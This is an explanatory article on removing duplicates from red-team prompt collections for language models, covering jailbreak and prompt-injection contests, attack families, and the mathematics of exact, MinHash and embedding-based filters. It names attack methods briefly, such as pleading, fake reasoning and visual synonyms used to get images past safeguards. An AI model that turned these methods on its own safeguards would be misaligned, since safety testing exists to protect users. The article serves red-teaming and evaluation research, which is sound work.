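# Removing duplicates from red-team prompt collections, and whether rare attacks are lost

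## What red-team prompt collections are and what they are used for

A red-team prompt collection is a stored set of inputs that people or programs wrote to make an AI system misbehave. Many collections also include the system's responses and a label that marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Red-teaming is older than AI. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to military war games, where a team thought like the enemy to expose a plan's weak points, and then to computer security, where teams simulate break-ins. A 2023 United States executive order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...", and *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) adopts that definition. The systems tested are mostly large language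 models, which take in text and produce text, and agents, which are language models that can also act, for instance by sending an email or editing a file.

These collections contain many repeats, because people who find an attack that works tend to send it again with a word or two changed. Their makers therefore delete duplicates or pick a smaller subset of prompts that differ from one another, which is called diversity sampling. The concern is that this also removes rare attacks.

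### Where the prompts come from

Some prompts come from testers recruited by a developer. OpenAI has brought in outside experts since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. According to Ahmad and colleagues, each tester usually logs the prompt, the response, the category of the problem, a risk level and the reasons for that level. Universities run similar, smaller exercises. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes one at Sapienza University of Rome, in which 48 master's students each had two hours to attack a model on assigned tasks, such as drawing out gender bias or false statements.

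Public competitions produce far more prompts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the AI system will read, such as an email or a web page. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar contest against a simulated email assistant, in which 839 participants sent 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 distinct prompts.

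Ordinary users also supply prompts, often without meaning to contribute to research. Some researchers use records of real conversations with chatbots. Others use sites such as JailbreakChat, where visitors uploaded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) and voted them up or down according to whether they worked. The site ran from early 2023 to 2024, and *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses it as a source.

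The remaining source is other language models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had an attacker model write queries and sampled 100,000 from a single instruction. Many teams mix the methods. One of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed used a model for breadth and people for nuance, and relied on the mix to bring in rare cases. Ten of the 22 reused other people's collections, along with any repetition in them. Two interviewees complained about repetition in AdvBench and BeaverTails, two widely used public collections.

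### The terms, with a harmless example

Imagine a library's chatbot with one rule: it must not give away how novels end.

A prompt is the input that the system receives, such as a reader's question "How does the novel end?" An attack family is a set of prompts that use the same method, whatever their wording or topic. For example, one reader might plead with the chatbot that an aunt is too ill to finish the book, and another that he lost his copy on a train. Both prompts are variants within a single family, pleading. The boundaries between families are partly a matter of judgement. Abdelnabi and colleagues sorted successful attacks from their contest into 12 families, while Dziemian and colleagues, who studied the same broad type of attack, settled on 27.

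The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour. If 200 prompts reach the chatbot and 10 of them draw out an ending, the rate is 5 percent. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Dziemian and colleagues divide 8,648 successes by 271,588 attempts, which gives about 3.2 percent. Contestants submitted only 67,634 of those attempts for judging, and dividing by that number instead would give almost 13 percent.

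Severity is how much harm an attack would cause if it succeeded. A chatbot that reveals another borrower's home address does much more harm than one that spoils a book's ending, even if only one person ever asks for the address. People who build collections often rank attacks this way. One interviewee of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues filled most of his dataset with requests about illegal acts because he thought them more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another warned that a jailbreak can look worse than it is, since the answer may be too inaccurate to use.

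The other terms concern similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with related meaning tend to lie close together. "When does the library close?" and "What are your closing hours?" should get similar lists, and a recipe for soup a very different one. Real embeddings run to hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

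cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

For (3, 4) and (4, 3) this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, which is close to the value of 1 for two embeddings with the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) it gives 0. A cluster is a group of texts that are close to one another by a measure like this. For example, questions about closing hours would probably form one cluster and questions about late fees another. Clusters may not match attack families, because a clustering program compares texts, while a family is defined by how its attacks work.

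### Four uses, and what a repeated prompt does to each

The same collection can serve different purposes. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, suggest that a team looking for new risks should want coverage of many kinds of harm, a team doing safety training should want diversity, and a team estimating how often a live product fails should want prompts that resemble those of real users. They find that improving one of these usually worsens another. The purpose also determines whether a repeated prompt is a nuisance or useful evidence.

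In a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts used to compare models, repeating a prompt gives it more weight in the score. If someone adds 40 copies of one successful prompt to the library's 200, and every copy works, the attack success rate rises from 5 percent to about 21 percent, although the chatbot is no weaker than before. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate as an estimate and argue that it is meaningful only relative to a stated threat model, which includes a distribution of the goals that attackers pursue. Copies change the mix of prompts even though no one decided to change it.

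Collections are also used to train the model itself or a safety classifier, a program that flags attack prompts. Abdelnabi and colleagues offer a subset of about 29,000 prompts for this purpose, all of which made the email assistant call its sending tool. Duplicates give one wording more weight in training, so the system learns the others less well.

A developer may instead want a list of flaws to fix. Ahmad and colleagues describe testers who used a class of visual synonyms to get sexual images past DALL-E's defences, which OpenAI then strengthened before release. A second copy of a prompt is nearly useless for this purpose. Hu and colleagues say the same of small edits, which produce new successful prompts but no new risk. One prompt from a family that nobody had noticed is more useful to an engineer than a thousand more variants of a known attack.

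Finally, a collection can be used as a sample to estimate how often failures occur. Jones and colleagues note that test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and extrapolate from the highest values to much larger numbers of queries. Repeats in such a sample show how common a prompt is, so if 300 of 1,000 readers send the same plea, deleting 299 copies hides its frequency. Repeats are informative in this way only if the prompts came from the population of interest, and contest prompts often do not. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a small number of skilled contestants had an outsized influence on their results, and that one person may send many attempts built on a single strategy. They were unsure how to remove that kind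 of repetition and left it in.

In practice, these uses overlap. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts that testers had written while looking for gaps, had GPT-4 generate more like them, and turned the result into an automated evaluation. A filter that works well for listing flaws may be unsuitable for an evaluation built from the same prompts.

### Three things that "rare" can mean

People call an attack rare when its family has few members in the collection, when its text differs greatly from every other prompt, or when it seldom works. These properties are separate from one another and from the attack's severity.

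One type of attack can be less than half as common as another and still succeed at nearly the same rate. In the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that promised rewards or threatened punishments appeared in 6,575 submissions and had a success rate of 4.0 percent, while attacks that planted fake reasoning appeared in 13,878 and had a success rate of 4.3 percent.

A prompt can also be unusual because it is unlike the other prompts in a collection. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran two clustering programs on their collection, representing each prompt by weighted word counts. K-means put every prompt into one of 500 clusters, a number set in advance. HDBSCAN, which forms clusters only where prompts are densely packed, produced 198 clusters and left 92,615 prompts unassigned. If that run covered all the distinct prompts, more than two fifths of the collection was unusual in this sense.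 Many of those prompts may well belong to common families, since attacks that share a strategy can look quite different, as Dziemian and colleagues observe.

Some prompts succeed only rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them when it answered each once, choosing the most likely next word at every step. When the researchers drew 10,000 varied answers to each request, 74.0 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A "failed" label after a single try is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is harmless, and a filter that keeps only prompts that have already succeeded can discard others that would eventually work.

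### Isolated and close rare variants

A similarity filter affects two kinds of infrequent attack very differently. One kind is the isolated rare variant, which has no close neighbours under the similarity measure in use. Suppose the library's collection holds 1,000 pleas, and one reader has sent a crossword whose solution spells the murderer's name. The crossword is an isolated rare variant because no other prompt resembles it.

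Another reader writes, "My aunt is too ill to finish the novel. Please tell me which characters are alive in the last chapter." This resembles the other pleas except for its final clause, which asks for a fact that the rule does not cover and from which anyone can infer the ending. A chatbot that has learned to resist pleading may still answer it. This prompt is a close rare variant, an infrequent attack that resembles a common one in text but works differently.

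There is some evidence that near-identical prompts can differ greatly in effect. Angell and colleagues had a model paraphrase 309 of their requests 25 times each. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28 percent with the most harmful paraphrase. The paraphrases asked for the same thing, and the difference in effect does not show that they belong to different families.

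### Three charges against the filters

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would involve filtering a red-team collection and counting the severe attack families that disappeared. The evidence on the three charges below is mostly indirect.

One objection to removing duplicates is that it can merge rare attacks with prompts that closely resemble them. When a filter matches several prompts, it keeps one, the representative, and deletes the others. If it matches the question about living characters with the pleas and deletes it, the collection loses its only example of a distinct attack, and the fix that follows will address only pleading. The maker sets how similar two prompts must be to match.

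Removing duplicates can distort how common each attack appears, even when every attack family survives. If a collection contains 1,000 similar pleas and one crossword attack, reducing the pleas to one makes the two attacks look equally common. Any success rate computed afterwards is then for a different mix of prompts from the one people sent.

The last criticism is that filters keep typical prompts and drop unusual ones. This applies mainly to methods that pick a subset, because a duplicate remover only deletes prompts that match another, and an isolated rare variant has no match. A method that favours prompts near the middle of a cluster, or that discards prompts outside every cluster as noise, could leave out the crossword because nothing else in the collection is like it.

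## Why repeated prompts are removed

The case for removing repeated prompts rests on four claims. An attack that appears many times counts too heavily in any score. Repeats also make the score look more precise than it is. If copies of a training prompt appear in the test set, a system can pass by recognising them. Finally, a model trained on a collection that still contains repeats learns the most common attacks and little else. If all four claims are true, removing repeats makes a collection better for measuring and for training, and the last claim implies that a model's learning of rare attacks improves most.

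Each claim can be tested, and each may justify something milder than deletion. A maker can use reweighting, which keeps every prompt but counts the repeated ones for less. In the library's collection, 1,000 similar pleas could each count as a thousandth of a prompt, and all would remain available to read.

### How repetitive the public collections are

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured repetition in two widely used collections, AdvBench (520 harmful requests) and HarmBench (200 in its standard set). Both work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company that stands to gain if existing datasets look poor.

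The researchers used a small public model to turn each request into an embedding, then computed the cosine similarity of every pair within a collection. They counted a request as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other request reached a chosen threshold, which they varied from 0.7 to 0.99, and as unique otherwise. There is no agreed point at which two texts become duplicates, so they ran the same test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for comparison. Because a prompt in a larger collection is more likely to have a match, they randomly sampled GSM8K down to the size of each safety collection. They consider this comparison a lenient standard, since one would expect real attacks to be more varied than mathematics exercises.

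AdvBench was highly repetitive. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11 percent of its requests were unique, compared with nearly 94 percent of the mathematics problems. Over 45 percent of its requests still had a match at 0.95, and over 11 percent had one at 0.99, which indicates an almost exact copy. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16 percent of its requests duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5 percent of the mathematics problems.

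These percentages are larger than the share a filter would delete, because a filter keeps one request from each group. For their own tests of models, Golchin and Wetter filtered both collections at a threshold of 0.9 and chose at random which request to keep from each group. That left 207 of AdvBench's 520 requests, a cut of 60 percent, and all 200 of HarmBench's. The about 32 HarmBench requests that had counted as duplicated at 0.85 therefore had no match at 0.9.

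The figures measure repeated goals more than repeated methods. AdvBench and HarmBench list requests an attacker might make, mostly in plain words, and a collection of jailbreaks could be more repetitive or less repetitive than these lists. Many of the requests also begin with the same words, which raises similarity scores. Golchin and Wetter chose their embedding model partly to limit that effect.

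### What repeats do to a score

Golchin and Wetter argue that each group of duplicates expresses a single harmful intent, so one response is enough to test a model on it, and the other prompts only give that intent more weight. They add that the problem can be worse for researchers who test on a subset of a collection, since much of a small sample may come from one group. They expect duplicates to make the model or defence under test look better than it is, because it gets credit repeatedly for handling the same request. They present this as a possibility and do not estimate the size of the effect.

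Repeats can also make a model look worse. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 commercial models 200 open-ended chemistry and biology questions to measure how often each would give potentially dangerous help. They then checked the questions for shared strings of characters and found 38 redundant ones, all from a public set of questions about laboratory protocols. To correct for this, they divided each question's weight by the size of its group of overlapping questions, so the largest group, with 12 members, counted as one question.

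When all 200 questions counted equally, Claude Opus 4.5 refused or returned nothing on 23.0 percent of them. Weighting the questions to correct for repeats raised the figure to 28.4 percent. The lower figure is 46 questions out of 200, and the higher is 46 out of a total weight of 162, so all 46 must have carried full weight and none can have come from the repeated groups. The model answered all the laboratory questions in those groups, so counting them in full made it look less cautious than it was on the rest of the set. The order of the models hardly changed, however, and Jin and colleagues give a correlation of 0.99.

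The first claim is right that repeats can distort a score, but the direction depends on which prompts are repeated. The score can be corrected without deleting them, as Jin and colleagues did when they kept all 200 questions.

Weighting prompts also has an advantage over deleting them when prompts in the same group get different responses. Golchin and Wetter assume that one response is enough to judge a whole group. Angell and colleagues' paraphrase experiment is evidence against that, since rewording one request made a harmful answer far more likely. If a filter keeps one wording at random, the group's result depends on which wording it keeps, whereas a weighted average uses all of them.

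Deleting repeated prompts saves money. Golchin and Wetter tested ten models, so dropping 313 of AdvBench's requests saved them 3,130 responses each time they ran the set. That is a good reason to use a shorter list for a particular test, but a weaker reason to discard the full one.

### Why repeats make error bars too narrow

The error bar on a success rate shrinks as the number of independent observations grows, halving in width when there are four times as many. A repeated prompt adds to the count but provides little new information, so treating copies as independent makes the error bar too narrow.

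Jin and colleagues count 162 distinct questions among their 200 and conclude that an ordinary interval would be too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. They add that repeats do not shift the average "in expectation", meaning over many collections of the same kind. That holds if models respond to the repeated questions as they do to the others, but in this set the responses differed, as the jump for Claude Opus 4.5 shows.

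The factor of 1.11 may itself be too small. To see why, it helps to have a general measure of how many independent observations a collection is worth, which statisticians call the effective sample size. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, use a version designed for attacks. Their report, from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that works on at least 75 percent of the requests in a field such as cybersecurity. They compare two models, each with ten known jailbreaks. If the first model's ten are minor variations of one technique and the second's are all different, the second model has more separate weaknesses and is cheaper to break. Their formula for the effective number of attacks is:

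N = (Σ*w*)² / (*w*ᵀ*Rw*)

Here *w* is a list of weights, one per attack. Timm and colleagues set each weight to the attack's chance of passing both a quick trial and a longer confirmation, so attacks that fail contribute nothing. *R* is a table of the similarity between every two attacks, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The bottom of the fraction is a sum over every ordered pair of attacks, including each attack paired with itself. Each pair adds the product of the two attacks' weights and their similarity.

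Suppose there are five attacks with a weight of 1 each. Three are identical, and the other two are unrelated to any other attack. The top of the fraction is 5², or 25. At the bottom, the three identical attacks form nine pairs with a similarity of 1, and each unrelated attack adds 1 for itself, for a total of 11. The effective number is 25/11, or about 2.3. If all five were unrelated, the bottom would be 5 and the effective number would be 5. Timm and colleagues divide the second effective number by the first to get a redundancy factor, here 2.2, and multiply their estimate of the attacker's cost by it.

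One method measures the similarity of two attacks by the techniques they share, not by their text. It divides the number of techniques the two have in common by the number that appear in either, leaving out any that every attack uses. Two attacks with quite different wording can therefore count as near-duplicates.

The effective number is 2.3, even though the example contains three distinct attacks, because the tripled attack dominates the average when all prompts have equal weight. For exact copies, deletion and reweighting are equally good. Deleting two of the copies raises the effective number to 3, and so does keeping all three and giving each a weight of one third, since the formula then gives 9/3.

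Reweighting does better than deletion when attacks are similar but not identical. If the three attacks had a similarity of 0.5 to one another, the same weights of one third would give 9 divided by 2⅔, or about 3.4. Deletion would still leave 3, because it would discard the information that only the two deleted attacks carried.

The formula also shows that the factor of 1.11 can be too small for a plain average. The repeated questions in FUSE fall into groups of 12, 9, 7 and 4, four groups of 3 and two groups of 2, and the remaining 152 questions have no near-duplicate. If a model always treated the members of a group alike, the denominator for a plain average would be the sum of the squared group sizes, or 486, counting each unrepeated question as a group of 1. The 200 questions would then have an effective size of 40,000/486, or about 82, and the interval would be too narrow by a factor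 of 1.56. The factor of 1.11 is right for the plain average only if responses within a group are weakly related, with a correlation of about 0.16. An effective size of 162 applies to the weighted average, or to the set after deletion.

The second claim is therefore sound, and the effect can be larger than a simple count of duplicates suggests. But the remedy is a better calculation, which Timm and colleagues make without deleting any attacks.

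### Copies in both the training and the test data

A system that has trained on a prompt may recognise it in a test, and its score is then a poor measure of how it would handle an attack it has never seen. Near-duplicates can have the same effect, and they are hard to avoid because makers of collections borrow prompts from one another. Golchin and Wetter found that StrongREJECT, another public collection, takes 25 of its 313 requests directly from AdvBench, and they left those 25 out when they tested models on both.

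*ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (Narendra, 2026) describes an audit for this kind of leakage. Its classifier detects prompt injections by reading the internal state of a guard model, a separate model that screens text before an assistant acts on it. Narendra wanted to train the classifier on some sources and test it on others, so the sources had to be distinct. The audit compared each source with all the others of its class, attack or harmless. It measured the share of prompts containing a run of 13 consecutive words that also appeared in the other sources, which catches copied text. It also measured the share whose closest match in those sources had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, which catches paraphrases. Neither share could exceed 5 percent.

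AdvBench failed because about 15 percent of its prompts had a close paraphrase in another source. It had little copied text, so a check for copied wording alone would not have excluded it. HarmBench also failed, with about 10 percent. Narendra excluded WildJailbreak, a large synthetic collection, as borderline at about 3.5 percent, although that is below the stated ceiling. Among the 14 remaining sources, the highest rate was 0.87 percent.

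Narendra does not measure how much the rejected sources would have inflated the classifier's score. The one relevant figure comes second-hand from *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026), which cites Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) for the finding that standard splits can inflate a detector's AUC by up to 8.4 points, compared with holding a whole dataset out of training. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt. Near-duplicates probably account for only part of that gap, because prompts from the same dataset also tend to share topics, formats and their authors' habits, which a detector can learn without having seen any test prompt.

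Reweighting does little to prevent leakage, because a memorised test prompt is misleading at any weight above zero. Of the four claims, the one about leakage gives the clearest reason to remove prompts, but a repeated prompt only has to be removed from either the training set or the test set. A developer can also keep every prompt in the collection by first sorting them into groups of similar prompts, then assigning each whole group to training or testing.

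Narendra's less selective rule rejected all of AdvBench, including the roughly 85 percent of its prompts that had no close match elsewhere. The loss is small when 14 other sources are available. But if a rejected source held the only examples of a rare attack, the classifier would neither train on that attack nor be tested on it.

### The argument that removal protects rare attacks

The fourth claim is that removing repeated prompts can give rare attacks a larger share of training, whereas the usual worry is that removal loses them. Suppose a developer trains the library's chatbot on 10,000 examples drawn at random from 1,000 pleas and one crossword. The crossword will come up about 10 times. If the developer first cuts the pleas to 50, it will come up about 196 times, and its share of the training will rise from 0.1 to 2 percent.

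In their work on Jailbreak-Zero, Hu and colleagues trained an attacker model to write prompts that get past another model's safeguards. They trained it on pairs of prompts, one that had succeeded and one that had mostly failed, so that it learned to prefer the successful kind. They reasoned that training on many similar successes would make the attacker rely too much on the most common strategies, and that thinning out those successes would push it to learn "from less common but still effective examples".

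Hu and colleagues thin the collection by computing an embedding for each successful prompt, finding the two with the highest cosine similarity, deleting one of them, and repeating. This removes prompts from the crowded parts of the collection before it reaches those with no close neighbours.

They compared three attackers. Each trained on 2,000 successful prompts per policy, a policy being one category of forbidden content.

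| Training prompts per policy | Distinct topics | Success rate | Policies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 drawn uniformly | 181.9 | 56.2% | 92.9% |
| 2,000 thinned from 3,000 | 216.1 | 54.9% | 92.9% |
| 2,000 thinned from 5,000 | 346.4 | 52.5% | 85.9% |

The number of topics is an average per policy, counted among up to 1,000 successful prompts. A policy counts as covered if more than a tenth of the attacker's prompts succeed against it. Thinning from 5,000 nearly doubled the number of topics but lowered the success rate by 3.7 points. Coverage also fell by about one policy out of 14, meaning that the attacker's success rate in one area of harm dropped to a tenth or less.

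The experiment supports the claim, but its evidence does not extend to rare attack families, because an attacker that applies one method to 346 topics would score well on this measure. The experiment also tested a model that writes attacks, and a classifier that has to recognise them may respond differently to thinning.

Hu and colleagues compared a varied set of 2,000 prompts with a random set of 2,000, which is the right test for a developer who can train on only 2,000. It doesn't show whether thinning beats training on all 5,000 with less weight on the crowded groups. Neves and colleagues use similar weights, by source, when they train their detector. Each prompt from a source of *n* prompts gets a weight of 1/√*n*, so a source of 6,400 supplies 8 times as many training examples as a source of 100, rather than the 64 times it would supply under plain random sampling. They changed several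 other things at once and tested on sets of 50 and 200 prompts, so their results cannot show how much the weights helped.

A rare prompt is also protected only if it has no close match. The crossword has none, but the question about living characters does, and Hu and colleagues' procedure may delete either prompt in a matching pair. Thinning makes more room for a rare variant of a similar prompt only if the filter classifies the two as different.

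## How filters decide that two prompts match

A filter can match two prompts because their text is identical, because they share many phrases, or because their embeddings lie close together. Two prompts from the library's collection show how these tests differ. The plain plea reads, "My aunt is too ill to finish the novel. Please tell me how it ends." The close rare variant opens with the same sentence but continues, "Please tell me which characters are alive in the last chapter." Ideally, a filter would match the plain plea with its rewordings and keep the rare variant separate.

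### Identical text

An exact filter starts by normalising each prompt, which means removing differences its maker considers trivial. Tokpanov, Millidge and colleagues (2024) describe a typical version of this step in *Zyda*. In a large collection of web text for training language models, they converted accented letters to a standard form, changed capitals to lower case, and removed punctuation and extra spaces.

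The filter then passes each prompt through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, so the filter can look the code up in a table and delete the prompt if the code is already there, without comparing prompts in pairs.

Changing one character in a prompt gives it an unrelated code, so an exact filter cannot detect that two prompts are nearly the same. For example, the code for a plea about "my aunts" is no closer to the code for the same plea about "my aunt" than to the code for a soup recipe. The filter therefore keeps rare variants that differ only slightly from other prompts, but it also keeps almost all rewordings of common attacks.

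Normalisation can still merge two different prompts. Suppose a reader sends a question about opening hours in which the capital letters, read in order, ask for the murderer's name. Converting the prompt to lower case makes it identical to the same question typed normally, so the filter will delete one of them.

In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found fewer duplicates with exact matching than with a lexical filter in their library of 216,938 skills, which are written instructions for AI agents. After normalisation, 4.5 percent of the skills had the same text as another skill. The lexical filter put 11.5 percent into groups of near-duplicates, including a pair that differed only in a version number and a date.

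### Shared phrases

A lexical filter breaks each prompt into shingles, which are overlapping runs of a fixed number of words. With a length of three, the plain plea gives "my aunt is", "aunt is too", "is too ill" and ten more. The filter then computes the Jaccard similarity of two sets of shingles, *A* and *B*, by dividing the number of shingles in both sets by the number in either:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

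The question about living characters has 18 three-word shingles and shares 10 of them with the plain plea. The two prompts have 21 different shingles between them, so their similarity is 10/21, or 0.48. For prompts this short, the result depends heavily on the length of the shingles:

| Compared with the plain plea | 3 words | 5 words | 13 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same plea with "sick" instead of "ill" | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0 |
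| The question about living characters | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0 |

With five-word shingles, the plain plea is more similar to the different attack than to a rewording that changes a single word. A filter with a threshold of 0.4 would match the plea with the different attack and miss the rewording. Thirteen-word shingles, which Tokpanov and colleagues chose for web pages, match neither pair.

Prompt length also affects how much a change counts. Sha and colleagues used five-word shingles and a threshold of 0.8. At that setting, changing one word in the middle of a prompt prevents a match unless the prompt has at least 49 words, so the filter keeps short rewordings of the same request. But two prompts that share a 500-word story and end in different ten-word requests have a similarity of 0.96, so the filter merges them.

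Comparing every pair of prompts becomes impractical as a collection grows. The 208,095 distinct prompts from the email-assistant contest form about 22 billion pairs. MinHash reduces the work by replacing each prompt's set of shingles with a short signature. The program applies a hash function to every shingle and keeps only the smallest value. It repeats this with other hash functions, and the values it keeps form the signature. *SkillCenter* and *Zyda* both use 128 hash functions.

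At each of the 128 positions in a signature, every shingle in the two prompts' combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two signatures match at that position when the shingle with the smallest number belongs to both prompts, and the probability of this is the prompts' Jaccard similarity. The share of positions that match therefore estimates the similarity, with a standard error of about 0.035 when the true value is 0.8.

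Locality-sensitive hashing avoids comparing most of the signatures. The program cuts each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers, and two prompts become a candidate pair if they agree on every number in at least one band. If their Jaccard similarity is *s*, they agree on a given band with probability *s*^*r*, so the chance that they become a candidate pair is:

P = 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

With 20 bands of 5 numbers, the chance is 0.9996 at a similarity of 0.8 and 0.47 at 0.5. Tokpanov and colleagues used 32 bands of 4 for a threshold of 0.4, and 9 bands of 13 for a threshold of 0.8. The formula gives these chances of a match:

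| Jaccard similarity | 20 bands of 5 | 32 bands of 4 | 9 bands of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Some programs then compute the actual similarity of each candidate pair and reject pairs below the threshold. Without that check, many pairs near the threshold match or fail to match by chance, and a second run with different hash functions could delete different prompts.

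Tokpanov and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 3.3 percent for their 0.8 threshold, which makes the filter look more reliable than the table suggests. Their figure matches the area between the curve and 1 for similarities above 0.8. This area is an average that weights all similarities from 0 to 1 equally, including those below 0.8, where there are no true matches to miss. Among pairs spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the filter would miss about one in six. The researchers also checked 4.8 million pairs that the filter had matched at the 0.4 threshold, and the share of wrong matches was close to what they expected. This check does not measure how many true matches the filter missed, because it covered only matched pairs.

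### Close embeddings

An embedding filter uses a model called an encoder to turn each prompt into an embedding. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each token. It then combines these lists into one for the whole prompt, often by averaging them. The filter searches for each prompt's nearest neighbours and matches any pair whose cosine similarity reaches the threshold. In a large collection, the search is usually approximate, so it can miss some neighbours.

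Embeddings can catch rewordings that share few phrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for copies of test problems. They counted a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it was enough to solve the test problem, whatever the wording. They used embeddings to find candidates, then had a language model judge each pair.

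Lexical filters would have caught very few of the confirmed duplicates. MinHash with a threshold of 0.8, combined with a check for shared 13-word runs, would have removed 0.09 percent of the duplicates for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and none for MBPP, a set of simpler Python exercises. These filters would probably catch a larger share in an unfiltered collection, because Olmo's developers had already removed duplicates that such methods detect.

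High similarity did not guarantee a duplicate, however. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, the search found many exact copies, but most of the other close matches were much easier puzzles of the same type. Two red-team prompts can likewise share a topic and a format without being the same attack.

### From matching pairs to groups

Matching is not transitive, so a prompt can match two others that do not match each other. Prompt A is the plain plea, prompt B is the question about living characters with the sentence about the aunt, and prompt C asks only which characters are alive in the last chapter. B shares its opening with A and its request with C. If B had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with each of them, it would match both at a threshold of 0.8, even if A and C were too different to match each other.

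A similarity of 0.82 corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees, so A and C can be up to about 70 degrees apart, which gives a similarity of only 0.34. A third link of 0.82 could bring the similarity between the ends of the chain below zero. In general, if two links have the same positive similarity *c*, the similarity between the two ends can be as low as 2*c*² − 1, which is 0.62 even when *c* is 0.9.

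Many filters group prompts by connected components, which put two prompts in the same group whenever a chain of matches joins them. If A matches B and B matches C, all three form one group, and a filter that keeps only A deletes C even if A and C are not similar. Longer chains can join attacks that are even less alike.

Tokpanov and colleagues formed groups in this way. If two prompts each have a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 to a third, their similarity to each other is at least 0.6. If each has a similarity of only 0.4 to the third, the two may have nothing in common. For example, pasting together two unrelated prompts of equal length produces a prompt with a similarity of about 0.5 to each. At a threshold of 0.4, that combined prompt would put both originals in the same group.

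Complete linkage is stricter because it requires every pair of prompts in a group to match. It would group either A with B, leaving C alone, or B with C, leaving A alone. Every prompt the filter deletes is then a direct match for the one it keeps from that group. The drawback is that some repeats remain. If the filter groups A with B and keeps B, it also keeps C, which matches B.

Another method, greedy keep-first, goes through the collection in order and keeps a prompt only if it matches nothing already kept. If the order is A, B, C, the filter keeps A, deletes B and keeps C. If B comes first, it keeps B and deletes the other two. The number of prompts kept can therefore depend on the order of the file, even at the same threshold. Still, every deleted prompt matches one that the filter kept.

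Hu and colleagues' procedure repeatedly deletes one prompt from the closest remaining pair. It needs no fixed order, but it still has to choose which of the two to delete. If prompt B is close to both A and C, which are far from each other, deleting B leaves no close pair, while deleting A leaves B and C.

Under any of these rules, B can still be removed as a duplicate of A, because the two match directly. Complete linkage and greedy keep-first only prevent further losses along a chain of matches. A collection's maker can limit the damage by recording what the filter did. In *Cookie-Bench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) logged every merge while building a benchmark of 1,000 requests for web pages, so that a reviewer could check individual cases.

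### Why one threshold does not suit every collection

One way to test a threshold is to sample pairs at each level of similarity and check how many are real duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues did this with programming problems, sampling 100 of the closest 0.1 percent of matches for each problem. The share that the judge labeled duplicates was near zero at the lowest similarities in the sample and between 60 and 85 percent above 0.8. Some of the matches it rejected above 0.8 were probably real duplicates, because the judge was stricter than the researchers on pairs in which one problem covered only part of the other.

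Raising the threshold reduces such errors but does not always separate rewordings from pairs that differ in meaning. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes a program that splits compound sentences into single factual claims and removes repeated ones, using the encoder BGE-large and a threshold of 0.92. "John Smith chaired the committee" and "John Smith approved the resolution" are different claims, yet they can score about 0.94. Two ways of reporting the same statement, "X said Y" and "According to X, Y", score between 0.93 and 0.95. A threshold low enough to catch all such rewordings also merges the two claims about Smith.

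Tran and colleagues also recomputed the share of repeated claims in 8,400 outputs at several thresholds. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 raised that share by 10 to 11 percentage points, mostly by matching different claims about the same subject. Raising it to 0.95 lowered the share by 2 to 3 points and missed some real rewordings.

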